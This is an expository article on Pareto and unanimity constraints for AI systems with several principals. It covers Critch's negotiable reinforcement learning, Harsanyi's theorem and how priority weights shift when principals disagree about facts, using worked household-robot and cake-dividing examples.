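# Pareto and unanimity constraints for AI systems that serve several people

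## An AI system with several principals, and what it means to leave no one worse off

An AI system can act for several people, firms or states whose wishes will sometimes conflict. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) opens with two such cases. In one, a couple buys a household robot and the partners give it incompatible orders. In the other, two nations consider running one extremely powerful AI system together, which would have to compromise wherever the governments disagree. Critch asks how the owners could specify in advance how far the system should serve each of them.

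One family of answers has the system maximize a weighted sum of the interests of the people it serves. Another limits what the system may do. A Pareto constraint, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, forbids it to leave any of those people worse off, and a unanimity constraint allows it to do only what all of them accept.

### From one principal to several

A *principal* is a person, firm or state on whose behalf the system acts. With one principal, the system has to learn her preferences, which is hard, but anyone can ask her whether it did well. With two principals, the best action by one's preferences may be the worst by the other's. Even with perfect information about what both want, the system still needs a way to choose when their preferences conflict.

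In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the move from one principal to several "a qualitative shift in problem formulation". They note that language models mostly learn from examples in which one user gives instructions, and that training usually reduces people's preferences to a single score.

When a system has several principals, they also have reasons to mislead it that a single principal lacks. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot that first watches a group of people make choices and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. A person alone with such a robot gains nothing by misleading it, since it is trying to help her, but in a group she may gain by making her wishes look stronger than they are. To do so she must choose things she likes less, and the paper explores how far this reduces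 the temptation. A December 2020 follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, found that if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions, their work reveals their preferences fairly directly.

A party may also walk away from a shared system. Critch argues that if the parties can't agree on what the system should do, they will get separate ones, which could lead to disputes between a couple's household robots, or to an arms race between states that leaves less time for safety checks. A shared system will only exist if each party finds it attractive. This is a practical reason to leave everyone at least as well off as they would be with separate systems, and it holds even for someone with no ethical view on the matter. But it protects each party only up to what that party could get alone, so a party with poor alternatives gets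 little from it.

### How the question entered AI research

Economists had studied group decisions for decades, and AI researchers already had methods for pursuing several objectives at once. Critch added the case in which the owners of a system disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit where Critch was then a research fellow, announced his result in January 2017 in *New paper*. Critch and Russell (2017) restated the theory in terms of principals and their agent in *Servant of Many Masters*. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) then built a simple working agent and watched how it behaved in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

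Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, include the subject in an agenda of twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction. They sort the directions by how many humans delegate to how many AI systems. Most earlier safety work had dealt with one human and one system, which they call single/single delegation. The couple and the two nations are examples of multi/single delegation, where several people rely on one system. The paper's "multiplicity thesis" holds that the single/single case won't last because, soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it or other institutions will copy it. The creators may also disagree about how to use it once they see how much is at stake.

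Sharing control could ease the pressure to race, they argue, and a group of institutions might refuse gambles that one of them would take alone. They also list ways it could go wrong, such as collusion, groupthink and one institution's failure dragging down the rest. They leave open whether any of this calls for technical work in advance. After comparing the successful treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when competing trading algorithms interacted badly, they conclude only that preparing is wise.

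Two of their remarks bear on constraints. The first is that people who can't agree on values or beliefs may still agree on a plan. The second is that nearly everyone may agree that certain outcomes are worse than the status quo, even if they can't agree on what would be best. The second remark supports a ban on outcomes that are bad for almost everybody. It gives less support to a stricter rule against anything worse for even one principal, because most real disputes are about outcomes that help some people and hurt others.

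### The terms

Not everyone who deals with a system is its principal, so a system that leaves no principal worse off may still leave other people worse off. In an example from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a procurement agent negotiates with a vendor; the company is the principal and the vendor is the other side. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that who the principal is depends on context, and separates those who create, use or profit from a system from the wider set of people it affects. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want all affected people to have a say in how developers build AI, and call them all "stakeholders".

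A *policy* is a rule for what the system does after every possible history of observations. The constraints apply to policies because a single action is usually too small a unit to judge on its own. If the robot runs one owner's errand on Monday and the other's on Tuesday, one of them loses out each day, but both may be happy with the arrangement.

*Utility* is a number that measures how good a principal considers an outcome. A policy rarely guarantees one outcome, so a principal judges it by its *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the principal thinks each one is. Critch and Russell use the example of a robot that divides a cake between two people. Each person gets utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. If the robot tosses a fair coin for the whole cake, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15,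 whereas an even split gives each person 20.

A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one principal better off and none worse off than under a stated *baseline*. In bargaining, the baseline is what happens if the parties reach no agreement. A policy π leaves nobody worse off when $E^j[U^j;\pi] \ge b^j$ for every principal $j$, where $b^j$ is that principal's expected utility under the baseline. If at least one of these inequalities is also strict, π is a Pareto improvement. The choice of baseline is disputed, and it can determine which policies count as Pareto improvements.

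A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other feasible policy is a Pareto improvement on it, so the definition needs no baseline. The even split of the cake is Pareto-optimal and the coin toss isn't, since the split is better for both people. But giving one person the whole cake is Pareto-optimal too, because any other division takes something from that person. Some papers, including Critch's first, use a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless another feasible policy is strictly better for everyone. A policy worth 8 to each principal would then be Pareto-optimal even if another were worth 8 to one and 9 to the other. The stronger definition, which Critch and Russell adopt, rules it out.

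Finally, under a *unanimity rule*, a policy takes effect only if every principal consents. Principals may withhold consent for reasons that have little to do with how well the policy serves them.

### Four options for one robot

Suppose Nora and Sam own the robot, and it does a few chores for each of them. This status quo is worth 5 to Nora and 5 to Sam, or (5, 5). Under option A, the robot spends all its time in Nora's workshop, and Sam has to work around it. Options B and C divide its time between them, B in a way Nora likes better and C in a way Sam likes better. The numbers are invented for illustration.

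| Option | Nora | Sam | Equal-weight sum | Pareto-optimal? | Worse off than in the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 10 | no | – |
| A | 20 | 2 | 22 | yes | Sam |
| B | 8 | 7 | 15 | yes | no one |
| C | 6 | 9 | 15 | yes | no one |

A robot that maximises the equal-weight sum chooses A, and Sam falls from 5 to 2. Maximising this sum means counting one unit of Nora's utility the same as one unit of Sam's. Comparing each person's outcome with the status quo does not require that assumption, because it involves only one person's utility at a time. If the robot must leave nobody worse off, it cannot choose A. It can still choose B, C or the status quo, though B and C both improve on the status quo.

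The table assumes that the robot has only these four options. If it could also choose by lot, B would no longer be Pareto-optimal. Drawing A with probability 1/7 and C with probability 6/7 would give Nora and Sam an expected utility of 8 each, which is as good as B for Nora and better for Sam. Sam would then have a one-in-seven chance of ending up with 2. The lottery leaves him better off than the status quo when judged before the draw (*ex ante*, as economists say), but it may not when judged afterward (*ex post*).

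### Optimal, better than before, and accepted by all

People often confuse three demands on a policy: that it be Pareto-optimal, that it be a Pareto improvement on some baseline, and that everyone accept it. A policy can meet any one of these without meeting the other two.

Option A is Pareto-optimal because no other option gives Nora as much as 20. But it is not a Pareto improvement on the status quo, and Sam would refuse it. Pareto optimality alone is a weak requirement. Critch acknowledges that a policy serving one player and ignoring the other can be Pareto-optimal, and that no two nations would agree to it. The first item on his list of future work is to account for what each side could get without a deal.

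Suppose the robot comes with a factory setting worth 6 to each of them. This is a Pareto improvement on (5, 5), but it isn't Pareto-optimal, because B is better for both. Nora may still turn it down in the hope of getting B, and Sam may turn it down in the hope of getting C. Because people bargain like this, nobody can work out from the utilities alone what they will consent to.

Acceptance can also come without either of the other two. Suppose two states each value their present position at 5. Each fears that if talks fail, the other will build a powerful system of its own, and that the race would bring them both down to 1. A mediator proposes a treaty worth 4 to each, and both sign because they expect 1 if they refuse. The treaty leaves them worse off than they are today, and a treaty with the payoffs of option B would have been better for both, had anyone proposed it. What people accept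 depends on which proposals they are offered and what they expect to follow a refusal. It also depends on what they have understood, since a couple can agree to a robot's terms of service without reading them.

A unanimity rule therefore needs a stated default, and the default can reverse its effect. Critch and Krueger suggest that when a committee oversees a system, some systems should require every member to agree to a shutdown, while others should let any one member order it. If shutdown requires full agreement, a single member can keep the system running against the wishes of all the rest. If any member can order it, the system runs only as long as everyone consents.

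### Constraints and objectives

The weighted sum is an *objective* that ranks all the options, and the system chooses the highest-ranked one. The rule against leaving anyone worse off is a *constraint*, which permits some options and forbids the others but does not rank the permitted ones.

An objective allows trades between people. The equal-weight sum favours A because Nora's gain of 15 outweighs Sam's loss of 3. The constraint rules out A however much Nora gains, even if A were worth 2,000 to her and 4.9 to him. This will count in the constraint's favour for someone who thinks Sam shouldn't have to bear a loss for Nora's gain without his agreement, but someone who cares about total benefit will object that it gives up a huge gain to spare Sam a trivial loss. The disagreement narrows if Nora can compensate him. Suppose she takes over his share of the cleaning, and A combined with this change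 is worth 17 to her and 6 to him. The combination is a new option that satisfies the constraint.

Yang and colleagues combine the two in a multi-user assistant that maximises a weighted sum of users' utilities within a set of permitted actions. One of their constraints forbids the assistant from satisfying a junior user's request at the expense of a conflicting request from a senior user, and another limits who may see which information. Neither is a Pareto constraint, because an assistant could obey both and still leave the junior user worse off every time.

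For Nora and Sam, the equal-weight sum and the constraint together don't pick a single option. The constraint rules out A, and B and C tie at 15. Nora prefers B, Sam prefers C, and the constraint permits either. Sam could try to break the tie by claiming that B is worth only 4 to him, which would put it below his status quo and leave C as the only improvement. The constraint therefore gives him a reason to misstate his preferences, just as the sum does.

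## What a weighted sum of utilities can and cannot do

The best-known argument for the weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi 1955) revived the idea that social welfare is a sum of individual utilities. By Harsanyi's account, the Pareto school's criticism had discredited that idea, and Abram Bergson had recommended letting people choose whatever formula for social welfare suited their ethical views. Harsanyi proved that a few fairly mild conditions rule out most such formulas.

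### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, each of which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For a system with several principals, the conditions, close to the form in which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them, are:

- Each principal ranks lotteries by expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that this describes anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. One axiom, independence, requires someone who prefers p to q to prefer a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r.
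- The principals agree on the probabilities. The theorem builds this into its set-up, since a lottery comes with its probabilities attached.
- The system also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function of its own.
- If every principal finds p at least as good as q, so does the system. If one of them also finds p strictly better, the system ranks p strictly higher.

It follows that the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, plus a constant:

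$$U = a_1U^1 + a_2U^2 + \dots + a_nU^n + b, \qquad a_j > 0.$$

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities. If any shift of probability among the outcomes leaves every principal's expected utility unchanged, the Pareto condition implies that the system's expected utility doesn't change either. By a standard result in linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever several others do is a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

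Nora and Sam's robot can illustrate what the theorem excludes. Their options were A, worth 20 to Nora and 2 to Sam, B (8, 7), C (6, 9) and the status quo (5, 5). Suppose the robot favours the worse-off person by scoring each outcome at the lower of the two utilities and maximising the expected score. B scores 7. A lottery with a 1/7 chance of A and a 6/7 chance of C scores 1/7 × 2 + 6/7 × 6, or about 5.4, so the robot prefers B. This preference violates the Pareto condition, because the lottery is better than B for Sam and equally good for Nora.

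*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) separates the effects of each part of the Pareto condition. If the system only has to be indifferent whenever all the principals are, its utility is still a weighted sum, but the weights can have any sign, so it could count one principal's loss as a gain. If it must also prefer an option whenever some principal strictly prefers it and none prefers the alternative, the weights can all be chosen to be positive. They may still not be unique. If a third principal's utility is the sum of the other two's, many sets of weights describe the same system, and some include negative numbers.

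### What the utilities measure

The numbers in the theorem come from choices among gambles. If a whole cake is worth 30 to Nora, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0, she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-in-three chance of the whole. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers needn't measure how well off she is.

Suppose Nora and Sam enjoy cake equally, and enjoy the second half as much as the first. Sam doesn't mind gambling, so his utilities for a whole cake, half a cake and no cake are 30, 15 and 0. Nora dislikes gambling, so her utility for half a cake is 20. If only half a cake is left, a robot that maximises the equal-weight sum gives it to Nora because her caution makes her utility for it higher. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would see no reason to favour either of them. Sen concluded that Harsanyi had established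 "only linearity", not utilitarianism.

Weymark (1991) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Expected utility is one convenient way to represent a ranking of lotteries. If every principal's expected utilities are positive, squaring them leaves each principal's ranking unchanged, but the system's score is then a weighted sum of the square roots of the new numbers. On this view, whether the formula is a plain sum depends on which numbers we choose to represent the rankings.

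Harsanyi replied that if people and policymakers follow the axioms, the right policy does maximise a sum of these utilities. He said that refusing to call them welfare would be a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but was right anyway. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" had no settled scale, so there was no fact about whether half a cake gave Nora half the benefit of a whole one or two-thirds of it. In her view, Harsanyi was therefore free to supply a scale, and the disagreement is only about words.

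Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen more directly. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, on a scale defined without reference to gambles. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that each person's well-being scale must match that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, up to the choice of zero and unit. It follows that any other observer who meets the conditions maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

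The argument depends mostly on their assumption, which fails in the cake example. A utilitarian who adds up enjoyment has to either override Nora's dislike of gambles or stop ranking lotteries by expected utility. Someone who finds the example plausible will probably not accept the assumption.

Neither reply settles how to set the weights. Multiplying all of Sam's utilities by three leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, but the equal-weight totals become 26 for A, 29 for B and 33 for C, so the robot switches from A to C. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes a common unit. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi reached weighted utilitarianism at most. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, but the observer must still be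 able to compare being Nora with being Sam.

How much this matters for an AI system depends on what its designers claim. They need only the principals' preferences among gambles to find Pareto-optimal policies, but to claim that the system gives everyone's well-being equal consideration, they need a measure of well-being in a common unit.

### Why every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some sum

Harsanyi assumed that the system ranks lotteries by expected utility. Critch and Russell derive weighted sums without that assumption. Their Polytope Lemma shows that for any given Pareto-optimal policy, there are weights under which that policy has the highest weighted sum of utilities.

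For two principals, plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are their expected utilities:

$$f(\pi) = \left(E^1[U^1;\pi],\; E^2[U^2;\pi]\right).$$

Suppose the system can draw a random number at the start, then follow π throughout with probability p and π′ otherwise. The point for this mixed policy is $p f(\pi) + (1-p) f(\pi')$, which lies on the line segment between $f(\pi)$ and $f(\pi')$. The set F of attainable points is therefore convex, because it contains the segment between any two of its points. With finitely many actions, observations and time steps, there are only finitely many policies that never randomise, so F is a polygon whose corners come from those policies, or a polytope (the same kind of shape in more dimensions) when there are more than two principals.

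Let π\* be a Pareto-optimal policy with the point (x\*, y\*), and let Q be the set of all points that are strictly better than (x\*, y\*) for both principals. Because π\* is Pareto-optimal, no point of F lies in Q. Both sets are convex, so a straight line separates them. This means there are weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, not both zero, for which every point in Q has a score $w_1x + w_2y$ at least as high as every point in F.

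Neither weight can be negative, because Q extends without limit upward and to the right, and a negative weight would give some of its points arbitrarily low scores. Q also contains points arbitrarily close to (x\*, y\*), so π\* scores at least as high as everything in F. Dividing both weights by their sum makes them add up to 1.

The proof doesn't require the principals to share probabilities, because each principal's coordinate is calculated with their own. This is why Critch and Russell can build on it for principals who disagree about the facts.

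Conversely, a policy that maximises the sum is Pareto-optimal if both weights are positive, because any Pareto improvement would raise the sum. But suppose Nora's weight is zero, and add an option D worth 3 to her and 9 to Sam. A robot that maximises this sum is indifferent between C and D, because Sam gets 9 from either. It may therefore choose D, which is not Pareto-optimal in the sense used here, because C is better for Nora and no worse for Sam.

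Critch and Russell state their lemma as an "if and only if" and allow weights of zero, but they define Pareto-optimality in the strong sense that excludes D, so the lemma is false in one direction. Critch's earlier paper and the later one by Desai and colleagues use the weaker definition, which D meets because no option is better for Sam. The lemma is correct under that definition, but the definition allows a system to harm one principal without benefiting anyone.

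Requiring positive weights repairs the strong version without excluding any Pareto-optimal point, because on a polygon every such point maximises some sum in which both weights are positive. C, for instance, has the highest score for every small positive weight on Nora as well as for zero. If F had a curved edge, however, the best point for Sam might maximise only the sum that ignores Nora.

### Which weights pick which option

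Give Nora the weight w and Sam the weight 1 − w. The options then score as follows:

$$A: 2 + 18w \qquad B: 7 + w \qquad C: 9 - 3w \qquad \text{status quo}: 5.$$

C scores highest when w is below 1/3, and A scores highest when w is above it. At exactly 1/3 they tie at 8, and B scores only 7⅓. No weight makes the robot choose B, though a mediator might well suggest it. If the robot can't use lotteries, B is Pareto-optimal, but the lemma doesn't apply because F is then four separate points and isn't convex.

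This makes the weights awkward to negotiate over. Critch mentions bargaining over them as a natural way to use Harsanyi's formula, before rejecting the formula for principals with different beliefs. Even when beliefs agree, Nora and Sam could argue over whether w should be 0.4 or 0.9 and it would make no difference, since the robot chooses A either way. But raising w from 0.33 to 0.34 cuts Sam's utility from 9 to 2. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between A, C and every lottery between them, so the weight doesn't determine its choice. Nora and Sam would do better to bargain over the policies themselves.

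Nor does any weight protect the baseline by itself. With w = 0.2 the robot chooses C, which leaves both of them better off than the status quo, but it does so only because A isn't valuable enough to Nora. Let A be worth x to her and still 2 to Sam. The robot chooses it whenever

$$wx + 2(1-w) > 9 - 3w, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad x > \frac{7-w}{w}.$$

At w = 0.2 the threshold is 34, and at w = 0.01 it is 699. For any positive weight on Nora, a large enough gain to her outweighs Sam's loss. With no weight on her, the robot protects Sam but would leave Nora with nothing to give him a slight gain. Someone who knows all the options could choose a weight that respects the baseline for those options, but they would have to check the options against the baseline to find it, and check again whenever the options changed.

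Adding the constraint to the equal-weight sum gives a different result. If lotteries are available and each person must have an expected utility of at least 5, the robot chooses A with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7. This gives Nora an expected utility of 14 and Sam exactly 5. The lottery lies on the line between A and C, so it is Pareto-optimal and, consistent with the lemma, maximises the weighted sum with w = 1/3. A also maximises that sum, so the robot needs the constraint to settle on 5 for Sam.

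### The case for each, and what each side rejects

The weighted sum ranks every pair of options, but the constraint leaves some pairs unranked. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) made a related complaint, agreeing with Bergson, Lange and Samuelson that Pareto-optimality can't guide social policy. To choose between B and C, the constrained robot needs a further rule, such as a bargaining solution.

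A fixed sum also keeps a system's decisions consistent with each other. Suppose the robot can give Nora a benefit of 3 or Sam 1 in one week, and Nora 1 or Sam 3 in the next. If it favours Sam heavily in the first week and Nora heavily in the second, each ends up with 1. Neither choice was a mistake on its own, since no alternative that week was better for both. Equal weights in both weeks would have given each of them 3.

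Most defenders of the sum are probably persuaded by the argument that it allows large gains in exchange for small losses, and that refusing such gains can be bad even for the people the refusal protects. Suppose the robot faces many choices like the one between A and the status quo, in which one person gains 15 and the other loses 3, and each of them is equally likely to be the one who gains. A robot that always accepts gives each of them an average gain of 6 per choice. Judged before the choices arise, always accepting is a Pareto improvement on always refusing. A Pareto constraint permits it if the constraint applies to the whole policy, but not if it applies to each choice separately.

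The first argument for the constraint is that it protects the person who would otherwise lose. Sam hasn't agreed to fund Nora's workshop, and a higher total doesn't help him. The constraint also needs no common unit of utility, so tripling Sam's numbers doesn't change the result. This is probably its main practical advantage, because designers of a shared system are unlikely to have a defensible exchange rate between the utilities of two strangers, let alone two states.

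Harsanyi's conditions can't all hold if the constraint is a general rule, and which one must be dropped depends on when the constraint applies. If it covers expected utilities, the system must break the independence axiom. Offered only A and C, the constrained robot takes C, because A is forbidden. Offered the 4/7 lottery as well, it prefers the lottery to C. But a system that ranks options by expected utility and puts C above A must also put C above any lottery between them. The economist Peter Diamond questioned in 1967 whether a social ranking should obey these axioms. Many people think it is fairer to toss a coin for something that can't be divided than to hand it to one of two people they consider equally deserving, but no expected-utility ranking can put the coin toss above both outcomes.

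Under that version of the constraint, however, Sam has a four-in-seven chance of ending up with 2. A defender who wants to protect him from that outcome must apply the constraint after the draw, which forbids any lottery that includes A. The constraint then permits B but forbids a lottery with a one-in-five chance of A and a four-in-five chance of C. That lottery is worth 8.8 to Nora and 7.6 to Sam, and both prefer it to B, so this defender has to give up the Pareto condition for lotteries.

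One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto-optimality, since people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that is unfair to them.

Defenders of the weighted sum can keep all of Harsanyi's conditions. They reject the idea that the status quo gives Sam a claim that Nora's gain can't override, and they have to accept that someone can compare her gain with his loss. Their position is easier to accept over many choices if Nora gains from some and Sam from others. But if Nora's projects are always the valuable ones, the robot will choose A every time, and Sam's utility will stay at 2.

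## How priorities must shift when principals disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but the owners of a shared system often won't. A couple may disagree about whether the roof will last the winter, and two states may disagree about how likely a third is to cheat on a treaty. Critch showed that in such cases a Pareto-optimal policy must change the weights on the principals' interests as the system observes the world, giving more weight to the interests of whichever principal's beliefs predicted its observations better.

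### A bet over a cake

Critch and Russell show why with their cake-dividing robot, which here serves Nora and Sam. As before, each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or cut it in half, and neither cares what colour the cake is. Nora thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be red and a 10% chance that it will be green, while Sam's probabilities are the other way round. Each knows what the other believes.

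An even split gives Nora and Sam 20 each. Suppose the robot instead gives Nora the whole cake if it is red and Sam the whole cake if it is green. By Nora's probabilities, this policy is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 to her. It is also worth 27 to Sam by his probabilities, so both prefer it to the even split.

The policy is a bet on the colour. Critch and Russell compare it to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer affects nothing else they will do, but once they have bet, whoever holds the money needs to find out the year.

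Nora and Sam can't both be right. If the true chance of red is p, the bet gives Nora an average of 30p and Sam 30(1 − p), a total of 30, whereas the split gives them 40 between them. Whether a system should honour such a bet is a separate dispute. Critch showed that it must if its policy is to be Pareto-optimal by the beliefs the principals hold at the start.

### Putting two outlooks into one decision problem

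The proof uses a standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state that the agent doesn't see. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on the state. It then takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, and a utility function scores the whole sequence of states.

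A separate POMDP represents each principal's outlook. It contains her beliefs about how the world works and how the system's sensors respond to it, along with her utility function. The POMDPs can differ in all of these, but they must have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps so that a single policy can run in any of them.

The proof needs one quantity from each outlook: the probability that principal j gives to the observations so far, given the actions the system took. For the first i observations it is

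$$P^j(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_i} P^j(s_1)\,P^j(o_1\mid s_1)\prod_{k=2}^{i} P^j(s_k\mid s_{k-1},a_{k-1})\,P^j(o_k\mid s_k).$$

The sum runs over all possible sequences of hidden states. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks the actions as things the system did, so that they are not themselves evidence about the world.

Next, imagine a coin that lands on 1 with probability $w_1$ and on 2 with probability $w_2$. If it lands on 1, the world works as principal 1 believes and the system's payoff is principal 1's utility. If it lands on 2, the world works as principal 2 believes and the payoff is principal 2's utility. The system never sees the coin. This set-up is again a POMDP, with the coin as one more hidden part of the state, and the expected payoff of a policy π in it is

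$$w_1E^1[U^1;\pi] + w_2E^2[U^2;\pi].$$

This is the weighted sum from the polytope lemma, in which each principal's expected utility is calculated from that principal's own beliefs, never the other's. So every Pareto-optimal policy for the two principals is, for some choice of weights, also optimal for a single agent facing the coin.

An agent facing the coin should work out from its observations how the coin probably landed. By Bayes' rule, after a history $h_i$ of observations and actions,

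$$P(\text{coin}=j\mid h_i) = \frac{w_j\,P^j(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}{\sum_k w_k\,P^k(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))}.$$

The probabilities with which the policy itself chose its actions cancel, because both principals know the policy.

The last ingredient is Bellman's principle of optimality. A policy is optimal for a single POMDP exactly when, after every history that could occur, its choice maximises expected utility given that history, taking its own later choices as settled. For the agent facing the coin, the expected utility of a choice α is

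$$\sum_j P(\text{coin}=j\mid h_i)\;E^j[U^j\mid h_i;\alpha,\pi_{>i}].$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same whatever α is, so multiplying through by it doesn't change which choice is best. What remains is the theorem. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if there are weights for which, after every history,

$$\pi_i(h_i)\in\arg\max_{\alpha}\;\sum_j w_j\,P^j(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))\;E^j[U^j\mid h_i;\alpha,\pi_{>i}].$$

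The "if" direction inherits the flaw in the polytope lemma, so the weights must all be positive if Pareto-optimality has its strong sense.

The factor in front of principal j's expected utility is her *priority weight* at step i. It starts at $w_j$, and with each new observation the system multiplies it by the probability that she gave to that observation in light of what came before. For two principals, only the odds between the weights matter, and they follow the usual rule for updating odds on evidence:

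$$\frac{\text{priority of 1}}{\text{priority of 2}} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\times\frac{P^1(\text{observations})}{P^2(\text{observations})}.$$

The system therefore departs from a fixed weighted sum in two ways. It evaluates how well an action serves each principal using that principal's own beliefs, updated on what the system has observed. It also shifts priority toward the principal who predicted better, which gives her more influence over the system's goals. Most people would expect better predictions to increase only her influence over its beliefs.

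The coin is only a device for the proof, since no fact about the world determines which principal's utility is "correct". But Critch points out that a person who behaved this way on behalf of several outlooks of her own might feel that she was finding answers to moral questions by looking at the world.

If the principals hold the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability. That common factor cancels, so the priority weights keep their starting proportions and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. The weights also stay fixed if Nora and Sam disagree only about something that the robot's observations have no bearing on. But the robot must still use each person's own beliefs about it, so Harsanyi's formula, which uses one set of probabilities for everybody, doesn't apply.

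### Who gets the cake

Let r be Nora's share of the total priority once the robot has seen the cake. Giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Sam scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20. So the robot gives Nora the whole cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Sam if r is below 1/3, and otherwise cuts it in half.

With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Nora's share of the weight to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so she gets the whole cake. A green cake lowers her share to 0.1, so Sam gets the whole cake. If their beliefs had been 60/40 and 40/60, a red cake would have raised Nora's share only to 0.6, and the robot would have split the cake whatever its colour. Both would want that, because the bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each.

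The more the principals dislike risk, the more they must disagree before a bet is worthwhile. The threshold here is 2/3 rather than 1/2 because half a cake is worth more than half as much to them as a whole one. If half a cake were worth exactly half as much, or 15, the threshold would be 1/2, and a 51/49 disagreement would be enough.

Other starting weights give other Pareto-optimal policies:

| Nora's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Nora expects | Sam expects |
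|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/19 | Sam | Sam | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | split | Sam | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | Nora | Sam | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | Nora | split | 29 | 18 |
| above 18/19 | Nora | Nora | 30 | 0 |

Splitting every cake, which gives (20, 20), isn't in the table. No starting weights produce it, because the bet is better for both.

Critch and Russell also prove that a robot can't reproduce the bet by looking at the cake and then maximising a sum with fixed weights. Let r be the weight on Nora, which is the same for either colour. If r is below 1/3, the robot gives Sam every cake and Nora expects 0. If r is between 1/3 and 2/3, it splits every cake and each of them gets 20. If r is above 2/3, Nora gets every cake. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it to Sam, so it could break the tie by colour. But Nora does best if it always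 splits, and then she gets 20, less than the 27 she expects from the bet. At exactly 2/3, Sam likewise can expect at most 20.

This is consistent with the polytope lemma, under which every Pareto-optimal policy has fixed weights. Those weights apply to whole policies, which each principal judges in advance by her *prior*, the probabilities she holds before the system has observed anything. Judged that way, with equal weights, the bet scores 27 and the split 20. Fixed weights fail when the robot applies them afresh after seeing the colour, by which time the colour has no bearing on what either person would enjoy.

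The system may even have to look for facts that nobody cares about for their own sake. Suppose the cake comes in a closed box, and opening it would leave both owners somewhat worse off. The best the robot can do for both of them without looking is 20 each, but if it looks, it can settle the bet, which is worth 27 each. Nora and Sam would both accept any loss below 7 to learn the colour. A real system could similarly end up spending effort on measurements whose only use is to decide between its principals.

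### What happens over many observations

If the robot's policy is to be Pareto-optimal, it can't settle each disagreement as a separate bet and start again. The theorem requires the odds to carry over from one disagreement to the next. Suppose the robot divides one cake today and another tomorrow. Nora and Sam add up their utility across the days, and both think the colours of the two cakes are independent. With separate bets, each of them expects 27 from the second cake. If the odds carry over, two red cakes put them at 81 to 1 in Nora's favour, and she gets the second cake. One cake of each colour brings the odds back to even, and the robot splits the second cake. Under this policy, Nora expects 0.81 × 30 + 0.18 × 20 + 0.01 × 0 = 27.9 from the second cake, and Sam expects the same, so both prefer it to separate bets.

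Over a long run of cakes, Nora and Sam each expect to end up with nearly all of them. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in a case of Critch's, where one party is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and the other is 80% sure they won't. If the two start with equal weights, the first party gets 0.9 / 1.1, or 82%, of the priority if the Horsemen appear. If they don't, the second party gets 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. By its own beliefs, each party expects to hold about 75% of the priority by tomorrow night.

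Small disagreements also compound. Suppose Nora thinks each reading of a sensor has a 55% chance of being high, and Sam thinks 50%. If 550 of the next 1,000 readings are high, the odds move in Nora's favour by a factor of about 150. An AI system that runs for years may take in far more readings, so a principal could lose almost all influence over it through a slight error about something neither principal had thought worth discussing.

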